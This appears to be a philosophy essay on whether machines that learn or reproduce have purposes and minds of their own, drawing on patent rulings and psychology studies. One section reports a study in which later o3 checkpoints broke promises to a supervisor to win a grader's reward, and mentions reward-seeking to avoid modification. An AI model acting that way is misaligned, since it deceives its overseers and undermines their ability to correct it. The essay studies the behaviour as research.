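These examples show that a machine can get information, and even code, from sources other than a programmer. They are weaker evidence against the claim that design fixes a machine's purpose. Somebody gave the learning car its goal, and mission control chose the rovers' destinations. Code that evolves under a reward, as in Avida, may have no author, but the researchers decided what to reward. Jaeger would say the same of anything a machine learns while people set its measure of success.

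Undirected selection among copies can fill this gap by giving a program a purpose that nobody wanted it to have. Learning might too, as Dretske thought, but exact copying does not.

### Whose sum is it?

It is doubtful that making a machine gives people ownership of its thinking, even when they also gave it its purpose. A pupil's beliefs are her own, even if she holds them only because of her teacher. A calculator's sums do seem to belong to a person, but to its user rather than its maker. When an accountant uses one to work out a client's tax bill, nobody at the calculator factory has thought about the bill. The calculator is the most familiar example of a machine whose thinking belongs to people, but it is no evidence that such thinking belongs to the machine's makers.

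*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005) debates whether a calculator does any of the thinking. Hauser argues that calculating is thinking and that his calculator calculates, so it thinks. Rapaport considers the reply that only the person using the calculator calculates, as one might say of someone using an abacus. He rejects this reply because he holds that anything carrying out a procedure for adding is itself adding. But he distinguishes a minimal sense of thinking, having at least one mental ability, from a maximal sense, having all or most of them. The calculator thinks only in the minimal sense. It cannot set itself problems or interpret its own answers, so somebody else has to, and this seems to be why we credit the sum to the user.

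But a person can set a problem and use the answer while someone else does the thinking, as an accountant's client does. Rapaport remarks that someone who had never learned to add could add with a calculator and still say that she didn't know how. Like the client, she would have the result without having worked it out, though an accountant understands the problem and a calculator doesn't.

So we should ask whether a machine understands the problem, can check the answer and has a use for it. A Moon robot that plans a route to a charger and corrects the plan when it meets a crater is closer to the accountant than to the calculator, even if it has just left the factory. Calculators that had built other calculators for a thousand generations would still produce sums for whoever pressed the keys. Reproduction doesn't separate these cases, though a lineage that reproduced without direction might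 eventually consist of machines that had no users and used their answers for their own purposes.

Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, argues that education shapes what people think but they can later question and reject it, whereas programming would deprive an intelligent machine of any choice about its life. The point about education helps explain why a pupil's beliefs are hers. The claim about programming is too general, because some programs revise their own rules. Some people also never free themselves from what they learned as children. The ability to revise a starting point matters more than whether a programmer or a schoolteacher supplied it.

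### Robots as cognitive subjects

Some engineers already describe robots as subjects that can check their own beliefs. Bielecka and Bielecki (2025), in *The problem of scene understanding by artificial autonomous agents*, start from the problem that a robot knows the world only through its sensors, so it cannot compare its model of the world with the world itself. It can, however, compare two of its own internal states. It makes a plan from part of its model and predicts what state it will be in if the plan succeeds. It then carries out the plan and compares its actual state with the predicted one. If the two match and it has reached its goal, it has reason to believe that part of the model.

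Suppose a drone's model includes a gap under a bridge that is wide enough to fly through. If the drone plans a flight through the gap and ends up in the state it predicted, it has a reason to trust the model, and no person has to read the result. The drone could succeed by luck even if the model is wrong, and people gave it its goal. Still, it does some of what a calculator's user has to do.

Bielecka and Bielecki nevertheless see a barrier, based on Kant. They say that AI systems can sort round objects into a group but cannot form the idea of a circle, and so cannot make judgements. They reason that psychologists have no account of how people form concepts, so engineers have nothing to implement. But parents have no such account either, and their children still form concepts. The AI systems that proved long-open conjectures in 2026 are also hard to describe as incapable of judgement. And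 it is odd to credit a robot with reasons to believe something while denying that it can judge anything to be true.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defends machine agency without asking who made the machine. He proposes three conditions for free will: the system must act on something like beliefs and goals, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. He thinks we should accept that a system meets these conditions if we can't explain its behaviour well without assuming that it does. A simple chess program doesn't qualify, because a rule that matches positions to moves explains its behaviour just as well. A system too complex to explain this way in practice may qualify.

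This account conflicts with the idea that a machine remains tied to its makers because they designed it. List points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped a person's character, humans would not have it either. He also answers Sven Nyholm, who argues that robots act only in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them. List compares a system that waits for instructions to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant, not absent. A soldier who acts only on orders is perhaps a closer comparison, since the soldier still acts even though the orders come from someone else.

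List ends by discussing corporations, which are artificial agents of another kind. People found them and write down their purposes, yet economists explain a firm's choices as the firm's own. Corporations also have owners, and a shareholder may learn of the company's decisions from the newspaper. If machines are similar, owning one doesn't make its decisions the owner's, and its being an agent doesn't rule out ownership. What the law allows people to own is a separate question.

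### Ends that the maker did not want

A machine might seem to have a better claim to its goals if they differ from its maker's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case. It studies versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from an automated process called the grader. This run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

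The researchers wanted to know whether a model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed the grader would reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

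| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the documents said the grader rewards finished tasks | Promises broken when they said it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers on style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. So training had not simply made the model more responsive to everyone's preferences.

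OpenAI did not intend this, but a machine does not gain an end of its own just by departing from its maker's intentions. A clock that runs fast does the same and has no ends. The late version of o3 is different because its behaviour depended on its beliefs. When the researchers reversed its belief about the grader, it mostly kept its promise. List's third condition requires this sort of dependence.

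Still, a grader's approval is an odd example of an end of one's own. A student who writes whatever the examiner wants to read is the author of her essays, but she is hardly independent. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seeking, in which a model pursues approval for its own sake, from instrumental reward-seeking, in which it pursues approval to protect another objective, such as avoiding modification. That objective would be a better candidate for an end of the model's own. Their measure counts both together, so we can't tell from it whether o3 had such an objective.

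Behaviour can be both the model's own and a fault in the product. If parents bring up a son to be honest and he lies to impress his teachers, their efforts have failed and the lies are his. The Moon robots' faulty receiver was likewise defective by the engineers' standard but useful to the lineage. Whether o3's pursuit of approval was its own depends on whether it had beliefs and goals, and its developers' disappointment doesn't settle that. The change happened within one training run, so reproduction played no part in it.

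### What makers may ask, and what they owe

Makers might claim a machine's service even if the machine does its own thinking. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be slaves, by which she means "servants you own", and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She says people determine robots' goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots acquire their intelligence. However indirect the route, she argues, robots exist only because people deliberately decided to create them.

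That last point is also true of many children, whose parents decided to have them and then decided how to educate them. Bryson's argument about responsibility is stronger. If people treat robots as persons, companies and armies can blame the robots for what the organisations have done. She compares this to blaming low-ranking soldiers for the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison while ignoring the chain of command that created the conditions for them. Her argument is a good reason to hold commanders and manufacturers responsible. But the soldiers had minds of their own, so the comparison gives no reason to think that something lacks a mind because it acts under someone else's authority.

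In slides for the *Ethics panel* at IJCAI, an international AI conference, Bryson contrasts people's authorship of robots with their relationship to "humans or other evolved systems". A robot lineage that had evolved without direction would belong on both sides. People would have started it but not written its later goals, so Bryson's argument from authorship is weakest there. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". This advice to makers leaves open what people would owe such a machine if somebody built one anyway or one evolved.

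Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that a machine's origin does not reduce what people owe it:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
3. So some possible AIs deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

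Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social differences are relevant to moral status. If surgeons replaced a damaged part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that did the same job, she would keep her rights, and she would presumably keep them even if the surgeons eventually replaced every part. Schwitzgebel and Garza also ask when self-replicating nanotechnology that evolved in the wild would count as natural, but they think the answer has no bearing on its moral status once we know its psychological and social properties.

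The argument concerns possible machines and does not identify any actual ones. A machine's origin could also matter to the second premise. Millikan holds that a creature with no history of selection does not think, so for her a difference in ancestry can be a psychological difference. Anyone who accepts this must consider a machine's past to establish what its mind is like. Even so, the past would matter only because of its effect on the mind, and a maker could not cite it as a separate reason to owe a thinking machine less.

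To a maker who might object that the machine owes its existence to him, Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that this adds to his duties, which would resemble a parent's to a child. They quote Frankenstein's creature, who tells his maker, "I ought to be thy Adam". Schwitzgebel's reason, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), is that people who create conscious robots are "substantially responsible for their welfare".

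The machine could have grounds for complaint even if its maker would never have built it without expecting it to work for him. Similarly, a couple who have a daughter only because they need help on the farm do not gain the right to keep her there when she grows up. She may owe them gratitude, and Balistreri allows that an intelligent machine might feel such a debt, but owing gratitude does not oblige someone to serve.

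To get round the problem, Steve Petersen has proposed designing artificial people who enjoy serving. Balistreri rejects this proposal and agrees with Mark Walker that such a design would rob the machine of its autonomy. Nobody chooses the desires they start life with, so the machine's desires can't be objectionable just because somebody designed them. The more serious complaint is that the maker would have fixed those desires for his own benefit and left the machine unable to reconsider them.

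Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, extend the argument to artificial life and deny that owing their existence to people would make such systems matter less. A maker's special duties are harder to extend over many generations. The engineers who released the first Moon robots would be partly responsible for the existence of the thousandth generation, but so would every generation in between. Great-grandparents usually owe a child less than her parents do. Parent robots might take over the engineers' duties if they were agents who could look after their offspring. Otherwise, the duties would stay with the engineers or their successors.

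Giving the machines rights would also harm people if the machines turned out not to have minds. Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, considers giving full rights to systems that are probably ordinary artefacts. In an emergency where people could save either two of these systems or one human being, they would have to save the systems and let the human die. The systems would also have a path to the vote and the right to reproduce. If one of them made a thousand copies of itself in a week, each copy would have the same claim to a vote as the original.

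## Court rulings and studies of ordinary judgement

Courts have already had to decide how far a maker's claim extends over things that reproduce, in patent disputes about bacteria, soybeans and a sheep. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Patents can cover only things that people invented, so the judges had to decide when something that reproduces is the work of people rather than nature.

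### An engineered bacterium

In 1972 the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty applied for a patent on a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil, which no natural bacterium could do. He had found a way to put four plasmids, pieces of hereditary material separate from the chromosomes, into a bacterium that could not itself break down oil. The patent examiner allowed his claims to the method but rejected his claims to the bacteria, because they were products of nature and because they were alive.

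The case reached the US Supreme Court as *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980). The law allows patents on any new and useful "manufacture" or "composition of matter", and the Court had to decide whether a living bacterium could be either. Chief Justice Warren Burger called the question "a narrow one of statutory interpretation". The Court ruled by five votes to four that Chakrabarty's bacterium qualified. Burger held that Congress had distinguished between products of nature and human inventions, and that a living thing could be either. The bacterium had "markedly different characteristics from any found in nature", so it was Chakrabarty's handiwork.

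Burger contrasted Chakrabarty's bacterium with a mixture of natural bacteria that the Court had refused to treat as an invention in 1948. Those bacteria helped legumes, as they always had, and the Court said then that they "serve the ends nature originally provided". The four dissenters in 1980 did not argue that Chakrabarty's bacterium was natural. Justice William Brennan pointed out that Congress had passed special laws in 1930 and 1970 to protect new plants, and had excluded bacteria from the second. He inferred that Congress had never meant general patent law to cover living things.

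Neither side discussed which generation of bacteria counted as the invention. They did not need to, since the claim covered any bacterium of the right genus that contained at least two stable plasmids of the right kind. Nearly all the bacteria in a tank ready for use on an oil spill would be distant descendants of the ones Chakrabarty altered. A descendant would fall under the claim if, and only if, it kept the plasmids, whatever its generation. If the law treated the Moon robots the same way, an exact copy in the thousandth generation would embody the engineers' invention as much as one in the second. Under most philosophical definitions of an artefact, too, an exact copy's generation makes no difference to whether it is one.

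### Eight crops of soybeans

Generations did matter in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013). Monsanto had invented a genetic change that lets soybean plants survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Farmers who bought the seed agreed to plant it for only one season and not to save any of the harvest for replanting. Monsanto set this rule because one plant produces dozens of beans with the same trait. If each plant produced thirty beans and a farmer replanted them all, a single bean would have about 656 billion descendants in the eighth crop.

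Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, kept to the agreement for his main crop each year. For a riskier late crop, he bought cheap beans that a grain elevator was selling as food. Most local farmers grew Monsanto's soybeans, so he expected many of these beans to have the trait. He planted them, sprayed the field with glyphosate, and saved beans from the plants that survived. He harvested eight crops this way before Monsanto sued him, and a lower court awarded the company $84,456.

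Bowman relied on the rule that a patent holder loses control over an item once it has been sold with permission. The Supreme Court held that the rule covers the item sold and gives the buyer no right to make new ones. Bowman also argued that the beans had made the copies themselves, since soybeans sprout naturally. Justice Elena Kagan rejected this "blame-the-bean defense". She wrote that "it was Bowman, and not the bean, who controlled the reproduction", because he had chosen beans that he expected to carry the trait, killed the plants that lacked it, and decided when to plant the rest.

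Kagan's reasoning depends on Bowman's control over the process, including which plants left offspring. He was like engineers who inspect the Moon robots after each cycle and order more copies of the ones they like. Kagan was careful not to extend the ruling to everything that copies itself. In another case, she wrote, the copying "might occur outside the purchaser's control", or it might be an unavoidable step in using the item for some other purpose. The Court did not decide such cases. If somebody bought a Moon robot and it escaped and copied itself, *Bowman* would not settle whether the buyer had infringed the patent.

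The ruling also separates designing a thing from producing it, two roles that the word "maker" usually combines. Monsanto invented the trait, but its staff never touched the beans in Bowman's eighth crop. Legally, Bowman made those beans, although he designed nothing in them. Kagan cited a dictionary in which one meaning of "make" is to plant and raise a crop. Philosophers who define artefacts would not accept that growing a bean makes it an artefact, just as planting an acorn does not make the oak one. If the eighth crop is an artefact, that is because of Monsanto's work on the trait.

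Patent protection also cannot serve as a test of artefact status, because it expires after about 20 years. Anyone may then copy the bean, but it is as much a product of engineering as before.

### A cloned sheep

Scientists produced Dolly the sheep by a new method, but unlike Chakrabarty's bacterium, she did not have a new design. Keith Campbell and Ian Wilmut created her in 1996 by fusing the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep's udder with an egg that had no nucleus. They patented the method. The Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, which held their rights, also wanted a patent on the clones themselves, whether cattle, sheep, pigs or goats.

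The US appeals court that hears patent cases refused in the Federal Circuit's *In re Roslin Institute (Edinburgh)* (2014). Judge Timothy Dyk wrote that "Dolly's genetic identity to her donor parent renders her unpatentable". The institute had argued that the clones were products of human ingenuity and that they differed from their donors in three ways:

- Clones grow up in different surroundings, which affect features such as size and behaviour. The court replied that the patent claims did not mention these differences and that the scientists had not caused them.
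- A clone gets a small part of its DNA, the part in its mitochondria, from the egg instead of the donor. The court found that the claims did not mention this either, and that the institute had not identified any effect on the animal.
- A clone is a later version of its donor. The court agreed with the patent office that this is true of every copy.

Dyk added that having the same nuclear DNA as a donor might not rule out a patent in every case.

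Dolly would not have existed if people had not set out to make her, but the court did not consider her a human invention, because she was an exact copy of a natural sheep and people had contributed nothing to what she was like. *Bowman* applies the same idea to a bean that people did design. An exact copy of that bean is still the engineers' invention, even if a farmer grows it. So in patent law, too, the source of the design matters more than who or what does the copying.

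Unplanned changes are a harder case. The Federal Circuit would not let the institute rely on differences that arose without its help. By that reasoning, the engineers could not claim as their invention a gripping arm that arose from copying errors. Their old patent might still cover a robot that had the arm along with the patented parts. Legislators can choose a different rule, as the American law of 1930 did for plants. It lets a grower patent a mutant plant that he discovers among cultivated plants and then propagates without seed, although he did not design the mutation. It excludes plants found growing wild. A similar law for robots could give rights over the gripping arm to whoever first noticed it and had it copied.

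None of these rulings helps to decide whether a thing has a mind. Suppose scientists gave a sheep a new gene so that her milk contained a medicine. Under the test in *Chakrabarty*, she might be patentable, while Dolly was not, but that difference would not show that only one of them could feel hungry. The judges were asking what Congress meant to reward and had no reason to ask what the thing could feel or think. Holding a patent is also different from owning an individual animal. The institute could own Dolly without having any right to stop other people from cloning sheep.

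### Raccoons and coffeepots

Psychologists have also studied how ordinary people classify things. In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil told children stories in which doctors operated on an animal or object to make it look like something else, such as a raccoon made to look like a skunk or a coffeepot made to look like a bird feeder. The children saw pictures from before and after the operation and said what the thing was now. An answer scored 1 if the child thought the thing had changed kind, 2 if the child was unsure, and 3 if the child thought it had stayed the same kind.

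In *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, Asplin (1998) repeated the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. The table gives the average scores from both studies. Asplin estimated Keil's scores from his graphs. Her own scores are for familiar animals and plants.

| Age | Keil: living things | Keil: artefacts | Asplin: living things | Asplin: artefacts |
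|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 1.75 | 1.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| About 7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| About 10 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.0 |
| Adults | Not given | Not given | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In both studies, older participants were more likely to think that an animal was still the same kind of thing after the operation, and people of every age thought that an artefact had become something else. But nearly all of Keil's ten-year-olds insisted that the raccoon was still a raccoon, while most of Asplin's ten-year-olds and many of her adults said it was a skunk. The interviews may explain part of this difference. Keil's interviewer knew the hypotheses and could talk freely with the children, and the conversations about animals tended to be longer. The extra questions may have encouraged children to reconsider. Asplin's interviewer did not know the hypotheses and followed a script. Her results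 suggest that people distinguish animals from artefacts, but less firmly than accounts of Keil's work usually imply.

Keil also found that adults did not call an animal a skunk if its parents and babies were not skunks, even if it looked like one and sprayed its enemies (Kelemen and Carey, 2007, *The Essence of Artifacts*). Asplin's participants were more inclined to name the original kind when she asked what kind of babies the altered animals would have than when she asked what the animals were now. The average for adults rose from 1.6 to 2.27. Eight participants, half of them adults, consistently said that the animal had become a new kind but would have babies of the old kind.

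Asplin asked about offspring only for animals and plants, since umbrellas and dustbins do not have any. The experiments therefore compare living things that reproduce with artefacts that do not, and cannot show whether people respond to being alive or to reproducing. The artefacts were also simple, and Asplin mentions that computers and cars may not fit the pattern because people cannot define them so easily by a single function.

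### Parents or designers

People seem to classify an artefact by what its designer intended, much as they classify an animal by its parents. Kelemen and Carey review experiments in which adults learned what an object was made for and what people now did with it. Adults called an object a teapot if it was made for brewing tea, even when its owner used it to water flowers. They also called an object a lampshade if its maker had intended it as one, even when it looked like an umbrella.

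People do not always classify an object by what its maker intended. In one experiment, adults read about a rubber sphere with a large suction cup, which a company made and sold to carry people over water. A team of dolphins pulled it. The adults would not call it a boat. Kelemen and Carey suggest that people try to make sense of everything they know about an object, and that these participants could not believe anyone would design a boat like that.

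A self-copying robot has both parents and designers. An exact copy of the original robot is the same kind of thing whether people classify it by its parents or by what its designers intended. The two methods give different results for robots that descend from mining robots but strip metal from other robots. If people reason about these robots as they do about animals, they will probably call them metal-strippers, because their parents and offspring are metal-strippers. If people reason as they do about teapots, they may call them broken mining robots, because the only designers in their history wanted miners.

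People also have views about where an animal's nature is located. Newman and Keil (2008), in *Where Is the Essence?*, asked 31 students about scientists who find an unknown animal, rock or piece of metal frozen in a glacier and take pea-sized samples from inside it. The students rated their agreement with two statements from 0 to 9. They gave an average of 6.9 to the statement that any sample would identify the thing, and 1.3 to the statement that only one special sample would. For animals, this fits the biology, since nearly every part contains a copy of the DNA. Newman and Keil did not expect people of any age to think this way about artefacts, apart from synthetic substances such as plastic.

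A robot built on von Neumann's plan would keep its description in one place, so a bolt from its leg would not identify it. In this respect it would be more like a teapot than a sheep, and people might therefore class it as an artefact even if it bred like an animal. However, its description would pass from parent to offspring and make the offspring resemble the parent. Children gave a similar account of animal inheritance in an earlier study described by Newman and Keil. They explained that a brown dog has brown puppies because "some very tiny brown pieces went from the mother to the puppy".

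### Which AIs people would rather not harm

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) tested how 11 features of artificial beings affect people's moral concern for them, which is a separate question from how people classify them. The researchers recruited 1,163 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person read 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and chose which being it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of the features, and the researchers varied the levels of these features at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers separate the effect of each feature from the effects of the others.

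The table shows how much more often participants chose a being with a feature than one without it. For most features, the comparison is between having it "to a great extent" and "not at all".

| Feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
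| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent, compared with somewhat | 8.4 |

The remaining feature was the being's purpose. Participants were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being meant for business, entertainment or scientific experiments than one meant for companionship.

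Autonomy had a clear effect, but it was less than half as large as the effect of acting on moral judgements. The researchers used the word as engineers do, to mean behaving without the need for human control. A lineage of robots that copied itself without supervision would have a good deal of autonomy in this sense. Ladak and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with mixed results. Children showed more concern for a robot dog that seemed to move by itself than for one under a person's control, but adults felt more uneasy about autonomous robots, partly because they saw the robots as a threat to jobs and to human uniqueness. The researchers suggest that people may show the most concern for AIs that seem to have good intentions.

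The percentages do not measure how many people think it is wrong to harm an AI, because participants had to choose between two beings even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either. Ladak and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which most people did not yet regard AIs as deserving moral concern, though many gave some support to protecting them from cruelty. The participants were also not a representative sample of Americans. The instructions defined every artificial being as "built by humans", so the experiment could not test whether human origin made any difference.

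### A missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied whether a machine can reproduce. An experiment could describe a robot that always behaves in the same way and vary three facts about it independently: whether factory workers or another robot built it, whether it can build robots like itself, and whether its plan is the engineers' original or has changed through copying errors. In two of the eight resulting descriptions, the robot has a parent but cannot reproduce, like a mule. All eight would have to mention the same amount of human supervision, or participants might respond to autonomy rather than reproduction.

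Participants should also answer separate questions about whether the robot is a human artefact, whether its signal is mistaken when it takes a sunlit rock for a charger and nobody is watching, whose plan it is carrying out, and how wrong it would be to harm it. They could easily say that a robot with a changed plan is no longer an artefact without changing their other answers. A question about how threatening the robot seems would help, because people may be alarmed by machines that multiply and so care less about them.

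The study would not need to be unusually large. In the experiment by Ladak and colleagues, the standard error of each effect was about one percentage point. Researchers who added reproduction as a feature in a study of that size could probably detect an effect of about three points, which is much smaller than the effect of autonomy.

Researchers could also adapt Keil's operation to a robot that copies itself. They would tell participants that engineers had rebuilt a mining robot to look and work like a welding robot, but had left its stored description unchanged. They would then ask what the robot is now and what it will build when it next copies itself. If the robot follows von Neumann's plan, it will build a miner, because changes to the parent's body do not pass to its offspring. In Asplin's study, eight people said that an altered animal had changed its kind but would have babies of the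 old kind, and they would presumably answer correctly about the robot. Someone who thinks of the robot as an ordinary artefact might expect it to build a welder.

### Concepts and minds

Such experiments would be good evidence about concepts. What a word applies to depends partly on how people use it, so if nearly everyone who understood the story refused to call the metal-stripping robots artefacts, a philosopher who still called them artefacts would need a strong reason. The experiments could also test philosophers' intuitions. Many arguments about Swampman assume that readers will find it absurd to deny that he has thoughts. Researchers could find out how many people share this reaction, and whether it weakens when Swampman is unfriendly or doesn't look human.

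But judgements about minds can be widely shared and still be wrong. Asplin's seven-year-olds said almost every time that the altered raccoon was now a skunk, though a real raccoon altered that way would still have had raccoon babies. Judgements about AI call for particular caution, because people's concern for a machine may depend partly on whether they like it or feel safe with it. In the conjoint experiment, cooperation with humans had a larger effect on that concern than trying to avoid damage did, even though an uncooperative person feels pain as much as a helpful one does.

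A follower of Dennett might object that having beliefs is partly a matter of interpretation, so people's judgements do bear on whether a robot has them. Even on his view, though, the test is how well the interpretation predicts what the robot does. A robot could pass that test without anyone ever having seen it, and being popular would not guarantee that it passed.
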